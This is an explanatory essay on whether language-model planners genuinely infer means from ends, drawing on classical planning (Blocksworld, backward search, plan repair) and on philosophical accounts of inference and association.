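# Do language-model planners perform genuine means-end inference?

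## What is means-end inference, and what is a language-model planner?

Means-end inference is working out what to do from an end and an understanding of what would bring it about. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. The philosopher David Papineau opens *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) with an example from one morning. He needs a haircut, and first thing that morning is his only chance for two weeks. The barber down the road would want to talk philosophy, so he chooses the one in Camden Town. The underground will be crowded, but the day is fine and the walk takes only twenty minutes, so he decides to walk and concludes that he should put on a particular pair of shoes. His end was a haircut, and he reached the choice of shoes by working out which barber to visit and how to get there.

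The classic account of means-end reasoning comes from Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics* III.3. He holds that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. A doctor, for example, takes curing the patient as the goal and asks how to do it. If several means would work, the doctor looks for the easiest and best. If only one would work, the doctor asks how to bring it about, then how to bring about the means to it, and so on until reaching something the doctor can do directly. The doctor then starts with that last step and works back toward the cure. If the chain ends in an impossibility, such as needing money that nobody can raise, the deliberator drops the project. Aristotle compares this process to a method in geometry, where you suppose the required figure is already drawn and work out what that implies until you reach something you know how to draw.

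Aristotle also says that we deliberate only about what is in doubt, so we don't deliberate about how to spell a word. A literate person may have a purpose in writing a word, but gets the letters right without working them out from that purpose.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write good plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports in a 2026 revision that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best conventional planning program tested against it. Success alone doesn't show whether a model inferred a plan from the goal or did something closer to recalling a spelling. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a set of planning tests for language models, notes that this is hard to tell from everyday tasks, since a model may merely be retrieving what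 it has absorbed about them.

### Planning as a formal problem

Much of the evidence comes from a branch of computer science that studied planning for decades before language models existed. Its simplest problem is classical planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a fully described starting state to a goal. Valmeekam and colleagues write such a problem as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain, I is the starting state and G is the goal. The domain specifies what sorts of facts can hold and what actions exist.

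Every action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), the facts that must hold before anyone can perform it. It also has effects, which come in two lists: the facts it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, del(*a*). If *s* is the set of facts that hold now, an agent can perform *a* only when *s* contains all of pre(*a*), and the next state is

*s*′ = (*s* without del(*a*)) together with add(*a*).

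A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in G.

Classical planning assumes that actions never misfire, that the planner knows everything about the starting state, and that only the planner's own actions change anything. These assumptions can fail in ordinary cases, as when Papineau's barber is shut, but they let researchers pose problems whose answers a machine can check. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits each one into two files. In an example from Corrêa and colleagues, the domain file specifies that trucks can be in cities, that packages can be in trucks, and that driving moves a truck between connected cities. The task file adds a truck in Paris, a package, and the goal of getting the package to London. A classical planner, such as LAMA, solves the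 problem by search. A plan validator, such as VAL, checks step by step that a proposed plan works.

The standard practice domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand uses four actions to move blocks one at a time and build required stacks. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and it is not in the hand.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x on the table; x clear; hand empty | holding x | x on the table; x clear; hand empty |
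| put down x | holding x | x on the table; x clear; hand empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | holding x; y clear | x on y; x clear; hand empty | holding x; y clear |
| unstack x from y | x on y; x clear; hand empty | holding x; y clear | x on y; x clear; hand empty |

### Three blocks, worked backwards

In an example with three blocks, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

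Backward search solves this much as Aristotle describes. It starts with a list of the facts the goal requires. It picks an action that would make at least one of them true and none of them false, and supposes that action to be the last in the plan. It then crosses off whatever the action supplies and writes in the action's preconditions. With *g* for the list, the new list is

*g*′ = pre(*a*) together with (*g* without add(*a*)).

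Repeating this step builds the plan from its end to its beginning. The search stops when everything on the list is already true in the starting state.

| Place in the plan | Action chosen | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | stack A on B | holding A; B clear; B on C |
| 5 | pick up A | A on the table; A clear; hand empty; B clear; B on C |
| 4 | stack B on C | holding B; C clear; A on the table; A clear |
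| 3 | pick up B | B on the table; B clear; hand empty; C clear; A on the table; A clear |
| 2 | put down C | holding C; A clear; B clear; A and B on the table |
| 1 | unstack C from A | C on A; C clear; hand empty; B clear; A and B on the table |

The bottom line describes the starting state, so the plan is complete. Its steps, read from the bottom up, are to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B.

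Stacking A on B has to come last because stacking B on C at the end would require the hand to hold B while A sits on top of it, which the rules never allow. C has to be put down before the hand picks up B. At that point in the backward reasoning, the only fact on the list that the starting state lacks is that A is clear. Unstacking C would clear A but leave C in the hand, and the list requires an empty hand. A program doesn't have these explanations, so it must try the alternatives. With *b* options at each of *n* steps, blind search may have to examine about *b*ⁿ sequences. Working backwards often keeps *b* small, because many actions may be possible at the start of a large problem but only a few contribute to the goal. A program can also search forwards from the starting state until it reaches the goal, and given enough time this finds a plan too.

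Taking the two goals one after the other works badly, because in either order, achieving the second means undoing the first. Suppose a planner starts by getting A onto B. It unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. To get B onto C, it then has to take A off again. *Blocks World*, a set of teaching notes from Cardiff University, follows this order through to a plan of ten steps, four of which cancel each other out. If the planner instead starts by putting B onto C, it buries A under two blocks and must take the new stack apart to reach it. Backward search avoids this problem by keeping track of both goals together. "B on C" stays on the list in the first two rows of the table, while the actions chosen there concern only A.

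Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* describes HACKER, a program that first tried a stored procedure from its "Answer Library" and wrote a new one only if it found none that applied. In 1973 Allen Brown noticed that HACKER had trouble with these three blocks, and researchers have since called the problem the Sussman anomaly. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had automated means-end analysis in the late 1950s with the General Problem Solver. Planners built like that program cannot solve the problem at all.

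Still, a correct answer to the three-block problem is weak evidence of lookahead. The ten-step plan is clumsy, but a validator would pass it. The six-step plan can be produced without searching from the goal, by following a fixed recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the required stack from the bottom up. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often used this recipe on Blocksworld problems. The recipe would also explain a plan by OpenAI's GPT-4 that Valmeekam and colleagues print, in which the model moved a red block to the table when the goal didn't require it, and so took six steps when four were enough.

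### Language models from the inside

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers make one. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network estimate the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far:

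P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly whenever its estimate of the next token is off. The training text often contains trillions of words. To write, the trained model produces one likely token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Further training on sample answers and human rankings of answers then teaches the model to follow instructions.

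A language model turns input text into output probabilities through many layers of calculation. Each token starts as a list of numbers, and each layer recomputes that list, drawing in information from other tokens. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every prompt while the weights stay the same, so if a model represents a particular goal as it writes a plan, we should look for that goal in the activations or in text the model has already written.

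Training a system to predict the next token does not mean that prediction is all it does, or that it cannot plan. Millière and Buckner call the mistake of assuming so the redescription fallacy. The training objective shaped the network, but it does not fully describe what the network learned to do, and later training adds other objectives. They are right, but rejecting a bad argument against planning is not evidence for it. A sceptic can drop the argument from training and hold instead that models interpolate, doing well on problems that resemble their training examples and failing as the resemblance fades. Only tests on trained models can settle that claim.

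Since late 2024, developers have also trained reasoning models, which write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. They usually train these models by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever led to answers that receive a reward. The trace can be very long. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its limit of 65,536 tokens on some of the problems that Corrêa and colleagues set. Since each new token depends on the text before it, a model can write down a partial result in the trace and use it later. Whether the trace also reports the process that produced the answer is a separate question, and calling it a "trace" does not imply that it does.

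Researchers have two main ways of looking inside a language model. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from the model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. In a causal intervention, researchers change the activations and observe the output. If erasing the singular-or-plural information makes the model use the wrong verb forms, the model was relying on that information.

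### Three things called a planner

People use "language-model planner" for three different arrangements. In the simplest, the model receives the rules, the starting state and the goal, and answers directly, starting with the first action. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) points out that errors accumulate in such plans because the model gets no feedback to correct them. For example, picking up a block that has another block on top of it can spoil every later step. If a direct answer involves any means-end inference, that inference must happen in the model's activations, because the model writes only the plan.

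A reasoning model can also use its trace to try a move, notice that it leads nowhere and try another before committing to a plan. Chain-of-thought prompting, an older technique, got ordinary models to do some of this by asking them to write out intermediate steps. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey, describes a shift from steering models with prompts and outside search programs towards training the models themselves to plan. The planners that Corrêa and colleagues tested had only the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, with no tools.

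In the third arrangement, the model is one part of a larger system. Some of these systems are agents, which carry out actions and return the results to the model so that it can revise its plan. In others, a search program generates candidate actions and the model only scores them. SayCan, a robot system that Valmeekam and colleagues mention, uses a language model to score the actions open to the robot. In still others, the model translates a description of a problem from ordinary language into PDDL and passes it to a classical planner. Given the three blocks, a system of this last type would return the right six steps, but the classical planner would have found them. The language model would have supplied only the description of the blocks, the moves and the goal.

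## What must a process have to count as means-end inference?

The right six steps for the three blocks don't show that a planner inferred them, and people who study animals have long faced the same difficulty. A greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to her nest, but Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported in 1938 that she completes the whole movement even if the egg disappears just after she starts, so rolling the egg doesn't show that she is trying to save it. Rats, however, can adjust what they do to how much they want the result. Balleine and Dickinson (1998) describe rats that had learned to press a lever for food and pressed it less often when they had eaten beforehand.

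On the least demanding account of means-end inference, an agent has a goal, G, which someone else may have set. It acts to bring about another state, M, because it represents M as making a difference to whether G happens, not because it values M for itself. If it learned that M no longer led to G, it would act differently. In Papineau's example, G is a haircut and M is being in Camden Town. If he had heard that the barber there was ill, he would have had no reason to go. The agent need not put any of this into words or know a causal law, since a mental map or an imagined run-through could carry the same information.

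Four conditions follow from this account:

1. The system represents the end apart from the present situation.
2. It represents the link from the means to the end.
3. That link causes the choice of means.
4. The choice changes when the end or the link changes.

Means-end inference requires representing an end and linking the means to it. An animal that simply eats whatever is in front of it doesn't need to represent an end. Chains of habit lack the link, since each situation triggers a response that produces the next situation. An animal can get through a long routine this way without connecting it to the food at the end, so it would carry on even when it had no use for food.

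The link between means and end also has to cause the choice, because a system can have a good explanation of a plan without having used that explanation to produce it. For example, a program might look up the six steps in a table and then print a correct account of why each one is necessary.

The last condition is needed, even though changing a cause should change its effect, because a thought can cause an action by fluke. Imagine someone so excited by the thought that one more block will finish the tower that her hand jerks and drops the block into place. Her thought caused the move, but she didn't choose it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, notes that philosophers have no agreed account of which causal connections are of the right kind. Requiring the choice to vary with the end and the link over a range of cases excludes most of these flukes, and an experimenter can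 test for that variation.

### The three blocks again

Backward search meets all four conditions. Its list of required facts represents the goal separately from the blocks' current positions, and it picks "stack A on B" because that action's listed effects include a fact on the list. If the goal changes to having A on C and C on B, the new plan moves C from A directly onto B instead of onto the table. If the rules also change so that a block must be wiped before anything is stacked on it, and the program is given a wiping action, it adds "C wiped" and "B wiped" to its list and includes the wiping in the plan.

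The fixed recipe of putting every block on the table and rebuilding from the bottom is a harder case. It uses the goal to determine which block goes at the bottom, and it handles new goals well. But it includes nothing about what stacking requires, so under the wiping rule it would put B on an unwiped C. Whoever devised the recipe presumably worked out why it succeeds, but a program can follow it without doing so.

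Forward search can also count as means-end inference. A program might simulate many sequences of moves, then make the first move of one sequence because that sequence reaches the goal. It has then represented the link from means to end without starting from the end, so means-end inference doesn't require working backward, as Aristotle described.

A short program can meet these conditions without wanting anything or believing anything about blocks. Anyone who finds it absurd that such a program infers means from ends needs a stricter account, and philosophers have offered several.

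### Untried means

In *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning*, Papineau reserves "means-end reasoning" for the use of explicit general information to guide action. Information is explicit, roughly, if it belongs to a system that can combine general facts to reach new ones. In *Human Minds*, he imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when they threaten it. If these are just two habits, the animal won't shake a tree when a predator threatens it and it has no apples. In a sense it has both of the facts it needs, but it can't combine them to work out that shaking a tree would help.

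This suggests looking for cases in which an agent pursues an end by a means it has never used for that end, and whose use for that end its ancestors never discovered either. Rats provide such a case. Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for dry pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they did not favour the chain until they had drunk the solution elsewhere while thirsty. No rat had ever quenched its thirst by pulling a chain. Dickinson concluded that the rats had combined two pieces of information in a sentence-like form. Papineau thinks that habits are enough to explain the result. On his account, the training left the rats with a desire for sugar solution and a habit of pulling the chain when they had that desire, and drinking the solution while thirsty then allowed thirst to trigger the desire. He is still willing to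 call this an inference.

In *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition*, Papineau (2001) proposed that only humans learn new means by watching others. *Human Minds* reports a counterexample from Akins and Zentall (1998), in which Japanese quail copied another bird's way of working a treadle only if they had seen that bird get food for it.

A plan that nobody has tried before is good evidence that the planner didn't retrieve a stored one, but weaker evidence of explicit knowledge, because linked habits can also produce new behaviour. This limitation matters more for language models than for rats, since a model has learned far more associations that it might link.

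### Must a reasoner see why the conclusion follows?

A stricter tradition starts from inference in general. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, holds that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. This requirement, called the taking condition, is meant to distinguish inference from one thought merely causing another. In his example of inference, he wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and concludes that the streets are wet. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, quote his contrasting example of a habitual depressive. Whenever this man thinks that he is having fun, it makes him think that there is so much suffering in the world, but he doesn't infer the second thought from the first.

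Applied to the blocks, this would mean that a planner that chooses "stack A on B" because the action achieves part of the goal must also take that fact to be a reason for the choice. Boghossian himself sets practical reasoning aside. His belief about wet streets goes on to affect his choice of footwear, but his analysis doesn't cover that choice.

The taking condition may lead to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Suppose you accept P, and you accept that if P then Q. Under the taking condition, you must also accept that these two premises support Q before you conclude Q. If that counts as a third premise, you must then accept that all three support Q, which adds a fourth, and so on, so you never reach Q.

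Boghossian has suggested that taking one's premises to support one's conclusion could be an intuition, which guides the reasoner without any further inference. He compares it to a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left, which seems to control his stroke without any reasoning. Smithies replies that the player does reason, only very fast: if the ball comes to my left, I'll hit a backhand; it is coming to my left; so I'll hit a backhand. Unless the player reasons this way, Smithies argues, we can't explain why the stroke is rational.

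McHugh and Way find another regress, this one in means-end reasoning itself. Boghossian defends the taking condition partly on the ground that we infer things with an aim. If we also assume that anyone who acts with an aim must believe that the action serves it, every inference would depend on an earlier piece of means-end reasoning. To infer Q from P, I would first have to reason, "I want the truth about Q, inferring it from P is a way to get it, so I'll infer it." That reasoning would need its own aim, and so would depend on still earlier reasoning, without end.

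The condition also seems too hard for simple reasoners to meet. Smithies gives the example of a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She seems to have inferred that her father is home, though she has no concept of one thing supporting another. McHugh and Way accept that reasoners *treat* their premises as supporting the conclusion, but this doesn't require any thought about support. It means using the premises in a way that would be appropriate only if they supported the conclusion.

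The taking condition also doesn't clearly separate inference from association, which was its purpose. Smithies observes that the depressive might sincerely take his having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and still get from one thought to the other by association. Given these problems with the condition, a language model might still infer even if it had no view about what supports what.

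In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum try to keep what is right in the taking condition without the regress. Someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will normally go on to think that Bertha is a cow, without consulting a rule. Her mind moves from thoughts with the first structure to thoughts with the second, whatever the thoughts are about. A rule that is part of a mind's architecture is not a premise, so Carroll's regress never begins. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call such a step a bare inferential transition, and it can be unconscious. Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people a sentence of the form "if p then q" and then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to be aware of it. This made q come to mind more readily, whereas flashing q did not do the same for p. A thinker who is also disposed to endorse the step, by thinking "p, therefore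 q", does the richer kind of taking that interests Boghossian.

Choosing a means doesn't quite fit this pattern. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that if you want Q and believe that doing P will bring it about, you will normally do P, but not if you also believe that P will bring about something you want to avoid. Beliefs and desires can't block a step that is built into the architecture. A good planner should drop a means that interferes with something else it needs, which is a reason to define means-end inference by what controls the choice instead of by one fixed rule.

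### Are language models only associating?

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager argue in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. They distinguish association from inference by what it takes to break the step from one thought to another. A good reason can break an inference, but not an association. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk may still feel queasy at the smell of it after learning that poison, not the fish, was the cause. Breaking that association takes extinction, which means smelling lutefisk repeatedly without being sick, or counterconditioning, which means pairing the smell with something pleasant.

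Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways of changing a language model. They argue that further training on text is a form of extinction. A toy model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop following "sleep" with "furiously" once its training includes enough text where other words come next. Training on human ratings is a form of counterconditioning, because low scores discourage an answer. Adjusting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, doesn't target any particular step. Models certainly seem to respond to reasons in chat, but chatting doesn't change their weights. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that a consideration can be a thinker's own reason only if the thinker believes it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, must be in its weights. They conclude that nothing a user types can become the model's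 reason.

The weak point is the claim about where beliefs must be. Goldstein and Levinstein, answering a different sceptic in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, separate standing beliefs from occurrent ones. A model's standing beliefs would be in its weights, and its occurrent beliefs would be in its activations, which change as it takes in a prompt. Today's models lose their occurrent beliefs when the session ends, but people forget things too. In planning, the goal and the rules usually arrive in the prompt, so a model's representations of them would be occurrent. Whether those representations control the plan matters more than whether we call them beliefs. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that learning from a prompt doesn't look much like association, as when a model sees 1 paired with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and answers 9 for 4.

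Gottlieb and colleagues make a more useful point against Stoljar and Zhang, who argue that thinking requires rationality, which language models lack. They reply that a bad inference is still an inference. Similarly, an invalid plan may come from means-end inference that uses a false belief about what some action does, and a valid plan may come from memory instead.

Representing the world is not enough for means-end inference either. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that they could read the state of the board from its activations. Nanda and colleagues then altered a square in this internal board, and the model's next move changed to suit the altered position. Millière and Buckner nonetheless see no evidence that the model plays out future moves to find a way to win. It may represent the current position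 without representing any end. They base this judgment on studies of the trained network. Inferring it merely from the fact that the model was trained to predict moves would be the redescription fallacy.

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence about their dispositions to act, and so about whether they have ends. For philosophers who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, agents that write software are a promising case, since they break an objective into subgoals, run tests and try again when a plan fails. But a user sets the objective, and a slight change of wording can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious objection. It is also a problem under the four conditions, because if the end and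 the link control the choice, rewording a problem without changing either should barely change the choice.

Millière and Buckner describe a further test from Patrick Butlin, who counts a system as an agent if it responds to how well its outputs serve a goal. Such a system can learn to choose actions that serve the goal over several steps. Many language-model agents arguably pass, but a system can pass without means-end inference. Reinforcement learning can give a program a score for every move in every situation, and the program can then pick the move with the highest score without any record of what that move leads to. When the goal changes, the program has to learn the scores again, whereas a system that represents what each move leads to can use the new goal at once.

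To credit a system with desires, Butlin also requires that it use its goals in practical reasoning and that it have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most language-model agents don't meet this standard because their designers specify their goals. They could still meet the four conditions for means-end inference, which allow someone else to supply the end.

### What "genuine" adds

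Someone who asks whether a planner's means-end inference is genuine may only want to know whether the planner inferred its plan, or whether the plan came from somewhere else and only looks inferred. The four conditions cover that question, and in that case "genuine" adds only emphasis. Other people use the word to ask for more, such as that the planner appreciate why the means supports the end, have an end of its own, or think consciously.

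Suppose two researchers agree that a model has the goal in its activations, represents "stack A on B" as achieving part of it, chooses that action for this reason, and would choose differently if the goal or the rules changed. One calls this inference, but the other, who accepts the taking condition, does not. They expect the same behaviour from the model, so no further experiment with blocks will settle their disagreement. The word may still matter for other purposes, such as Boghossian's aim of explaining why we hold people responsible for reasoning badly.

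Calling a process associative may not settle whether it counts as means-end inference. In a 2019 paper, Cameron Buckner counts some associative judgements as a minimal form of practical inference. His example is a group of lions that normally leave giraffes alone but have learned to attack one stuck in a sandy riverbed, where it can't kick.

Whatever we call the process, it is a question of fact whether a model represents the goal when it writes its first step, whether it represents what that step achieves, and whether changing either would change the plan. The answers may differ from one problem to the next. Millière and Buckner discuss work by Kim and colleagues (2025) on syllogisms, short arguments such as "all men are mortal; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is mortal". It suggests that language models can form a general mechanism for solving syllogisms on any subject, but that a model's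 knowledge of the world can override this mechanism when the two conflict. If planning works like that, the same model could infer its plan for one arrangement of blocks and fall back on a familiar pattern for another.

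## Is adapting a remembered plan an alternative to means-end inference or a form of it?

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that language models always fall back on familiar patterns, and that what looks like planning is "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly the record stored in it, a language model rebuilds likely text word by word and may fail to reproduce even an answer that was in its training data. Kambhampati thinks that mixing and matching patterns in this way explains both why models seem creative and why they make things up. He made the same argument in a 2023 post for *Communications of the ACM*. Both pieces concern models up to GPT-4, which predates reasoning models.

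On Kambhampati's account, a planner needs knowledge, which includes what each action requires and does, standard recipes, and plans that worked before. It also has to assemble this knowledge into a workable plan, in which the steps toward one goal don't interfere with another. Kambhampati grants that language models are a rich source of the knowledge but denies that they assemble it. A chatbot's wedding plan can seem finished because nobody intends to carry it out as written. A model may also succeed without assembling anything if it has seen a case that closely matches the problem.

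He argues partly that nothing about how language models are trained or used suggests that they reason, which comes close to the redescription fallacy. His group's tests are better evidence, because GPT-4's plans got much worse when the researchers renamed the actions and objects. He also says that training a model on planning problems and their solutions only turns planning into retrieval from memory. This doesn't follow, because such training might give the model either many stored plans or a procedure that checks what each action requires. Both would be in the weights, but it would be odd to call using that procedure retrieval.

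### Four ways to use memory

A planner could use memory to solve the three-block problem in at least four ways. It could recite the six steps, which are easy to find in print because the problem is famous. It could fill in a template, such as "unstack X from Y, put down X, pick up Z, stack Z on X, pick up Y, stack Y on Z". It could apply a general recipe for the whole domain, such as putting every block on the table and then building up. Or it could take a plan for another goal and repair it. "Approximate retrieval" could describe any of these methods, or a blend of them with mistakes.

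Planners in symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit facts and rules, used memory decades before language models existed. Hammond (1986), in *CHEF*, describes a program that made new cooking plans by adapting old ones. It filed each successful plan under the goals it satisfied and the problems it avoided, and each failure under the features that predicted it, so that it could anticipate the same problem later. But CHEF did not store why each step was in a plan. Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, object that its rules for changing a plan could therefore produce one that was wrong even by the program's own knowledge. CHEF used its goals to help select an old plan, but it did not check whether the altered steps would still achieve them until it ran a simulator, which caught errors for it to repair.

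Carbonell (1983) proposed storing the reasons behind a plan along with its steps. His example is quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. A programmer who has just written it in one language, Pascal, can easily write it in another, Lisp, although the two programs may look nothing alike. The programmer can reuse the strategy of dividing the list but may need to choose a different way to store it. This is harder for someone who has only the finished Pascal code, which shows the steps but not the decisions behind them. In Carbonell's method, called derivational analogy, a program records each decision, the reasons for it and the alternatives it rejected. Before reusing a step, the program checks whether the reasons still hold.

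Veloso and Carbonell (1993), in *Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY*, built this into a working planner. In one of their problems, a rocket that can fly only once, in one direction, must deliver two objects. If it delivers one before loading the other, the second is stranded. The planner finds by search that it must load both before flying, and it records which goal or precondition each step served and why the abandoned attempts failed. In a similar problem, this record guides the search, but the planner can change or skip any decision whose reasons no longer apply. The planner still works backward from its goals, so a remembered case shortens the backward search without replacing it.

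Kambhampati himself helped to build one of these planners. PRIAR, the program that Kambhampati and Hendler describe, reuses old plans with the help of a "validation structure", a set of links that explains why the plan is correct. Each link has four parts,

(*E*, *s*, *C*, *d*),

meaning that effect *E* of step *s* supplies condition *C*, which a later step *d* needs. The goal counts as a final step that needs every required fact. When the problem changes, PRIAR looks for links that have gone wrong. In their example, blocks A, B and C start on the table and the goal is A on B and B on C. If A no longer has to be on B, the link from stacking A on B to the goal is unnecessary. If A now has to be on a new block, D, a link is missing. If D starts out on top of A, the link that relied on A being clear fails. PRIAR removes what is unnecessary and passes the gaps to an ordinary planner to fill.

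### Two ways to adapt the six steps

The three blocks start as before, with C on A, and A and B on the table. The planner remembers the six-step plan for putting A on B and B on C, but the goal is now A on C and C on B.

The new goal is the old one with B and C exchanged, so the planner might exchange B and C throughout the plan. The resulting plan fails at its first step, "unstack B from A", because B isn't on A. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, state that renaming is enough when the objects in the two problems correspond one to one and the correspondence matches the starting facts as well as the goals. The exchanged plan would have worked if B had been on A and C on the table. But the planner could make the exchange, and even check whether the two problems match, without any information about what unstacking does.

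The alternative is to look at what each remembered step was for.

| Remembered step | What it supplied | Under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| unstack C from A | A clear, for picking up A; C in the hand, for putting C down | keep |
| put down C | hand empty, for picking up B; C clear, for stacking B on C | drop |
| pick up B | B in the hand, for stacking B on C | drop |
| stack B on C | B on C, for the goal; hand empty, for picking up A; B clear, for stacking A on B | drop |
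| pick up A | A in the hand, for stacking A on B | keep |
| stack A on B | A on B, for the goal | drop |

No step in the remembered plan puts C on B or A on C. Stacking C on B would achieve the first condition. This requires C to be in the hand, which unstacking C from A achieves, and B to be clear, which is true from the start. Stacking A on C would achieve the second condition. This requires A to be in the hand, which picking up A achieves, and C to be clear, which it is after being stacked on B. Picking up A requires an empty hand, and stacking C on B also achieves that. The repaired plan is to unstack C from A, stack C on B, pick up A, and stack A on C.

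Only the repair used a link from means to end. Under the wiping rule, a planner that swaps names would produce the same plan as before, because the goal and starting positions have not changed. A planner that repairs by checking links would find that no step meets the new precondition for stacking, and would add the wiping.

### Is repair easier than planning?

Nebel and Koehler proved that, in the worst case, repairing a plan is no easier than making one, even if the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact. If such small repairs were always easy, a planner could start with an empty goal, which a plan with no steps achieves, and add one required fact at a time, repairing the plan after each. It could reach any achievable goal this way, so planning would be easy in general. But classical planning belongs to a class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method.

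Trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make planning harder. Nebel and Koehler describe problems that are easy to plan from scratch, but for which finding a plan that preserves a given number of the old steps is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Matching the objects in the old plan to those in the new problem is also hard, even in Blocksworld when the goal has several stacks.

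These results concern the hardest cases, and Nebel and Koehler accept that reuse often saves time. Kambhampati and Hendler report that PRIAR reduced the computation needed for planning in Blocksworld by up to one or two orders of magnitude, though Nebel and Koehler reply that the test problems were easy. For the debate about language models, the proof means that having a large store of old plans does not, in general, remove the work of planning. A model that reliably solved hard and varied problems by adapting remembered plans would have to do much of that work while adapting them. Solving Blocksworld problems isn't evidence that a model does this work, because a simple recipe makes it easy to find a plan in Blocksworld.

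### The recipe that always works

Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, set out the table-first recipe as an algorithm:

1. Read the goal as a set of stacks.
2. Move every block to the table.
3. Build each stack from the bottom up.

If moving a block from one place to another counts as a single action, the recipe takes at most 2*m* moves for *m* blocks, and the time needed to produce the plan grows in proportion to the size of the problem. A better version moves a block straight to its final position whenever it can, and leaves alone any block that is already there. If *q* blocks start in their final positions, every plan needs at least *m* − *q* moves and this version uses at most 2(*m* − *q*), so its plans are at most twice as long as necessary. On the three-block problem that gave early planners trouble, it immediately finds the shortest plan, which is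 to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Slaney and Thiebaux report in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* that programs using such methods handle ten thousand blocks in a second.

Always finding the shortest plan is much harder. Blocks can obstruct one another so that the planner has to put at least one on the table temporarily, and moving one may free several others while moving another frees none. Gupta and Nau show that the need to choose well among these moves makes the problem NP-hard.

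The recipe is a hard case because it always works under the standard rules and needs almost no search. Its building stage pairs each required fact with the move that achieves it. For example, if B belongs on C and C is in place, the recipe moves B onto C. But that pairing is fixed in advance, and nothing in the recipe represents why the blocks go to the table first. Suppose the table has room for only two blocks, and A and B already fill it. The repaired four-step plan still works because it never puts a block on the table. The basic recipe fails because it requires putting C there. Gupta and Nau note that a limited table requires different algorithms, and the recipe doesn't help find one.

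A planner could, however, adopt the recipe through means-end inference. It might work out that a block on the table with nothing on top of it can go anywhere, so putting every block there makes any stack possible, and choose the recipe for that reason. The recipe would then be the means, and the individual moves would follow from it without further deliberation, like the letters in Aristotle's example of spelling. Kambhampati leaves room for this when he says that using a shortcut is reasoning only if you can establish from first principles that it is correct. His standard is stricter than the four conditions, which require the link to cause the choice but don't require a proof. Corrêa and colleagues often saw Gemini 3.1 Pro clear every block to the table, but the plan alone doesn't show whether the model chose the recipe for a reason or reproduced it.

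### People reuse plans too

Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, describes a father who asks his two-year-old which way to turn at an intersection. The child picks the way they went to the supermarket the day before and explains, "I have a memory: Buy donut." Experts rely on memory too, and Veloso and Carbonell even say that expertise consists of rapidly selecting and applying past experience. If using a remembered plan ruled out means-end inference, much skilled human action would not count, and it would be strange to hold models to a standard that surgeons and chess players don't meet.

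The sceptic can accept all of this and ask what happens when the plan no longer fits. A child who wanted a donut, heard that the supermarket had run out, and took the same turn anyway would be following a habit. Reusing a plan without any grasp of why its steps work fails the four conditions, because nothing represents the link between the steps and the end, and it fails the taking condition too. Filling in a template might just count as one of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's bare inferential transitions, if a goal of one form led to a plan of the matching form whatever the blocks were called. It still wouldn't be means-end inference, because the template doesn't represent what the steps achieve.

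I find the sceptic's argument the better one, but it doesn't apply to everything that people call retrieval.

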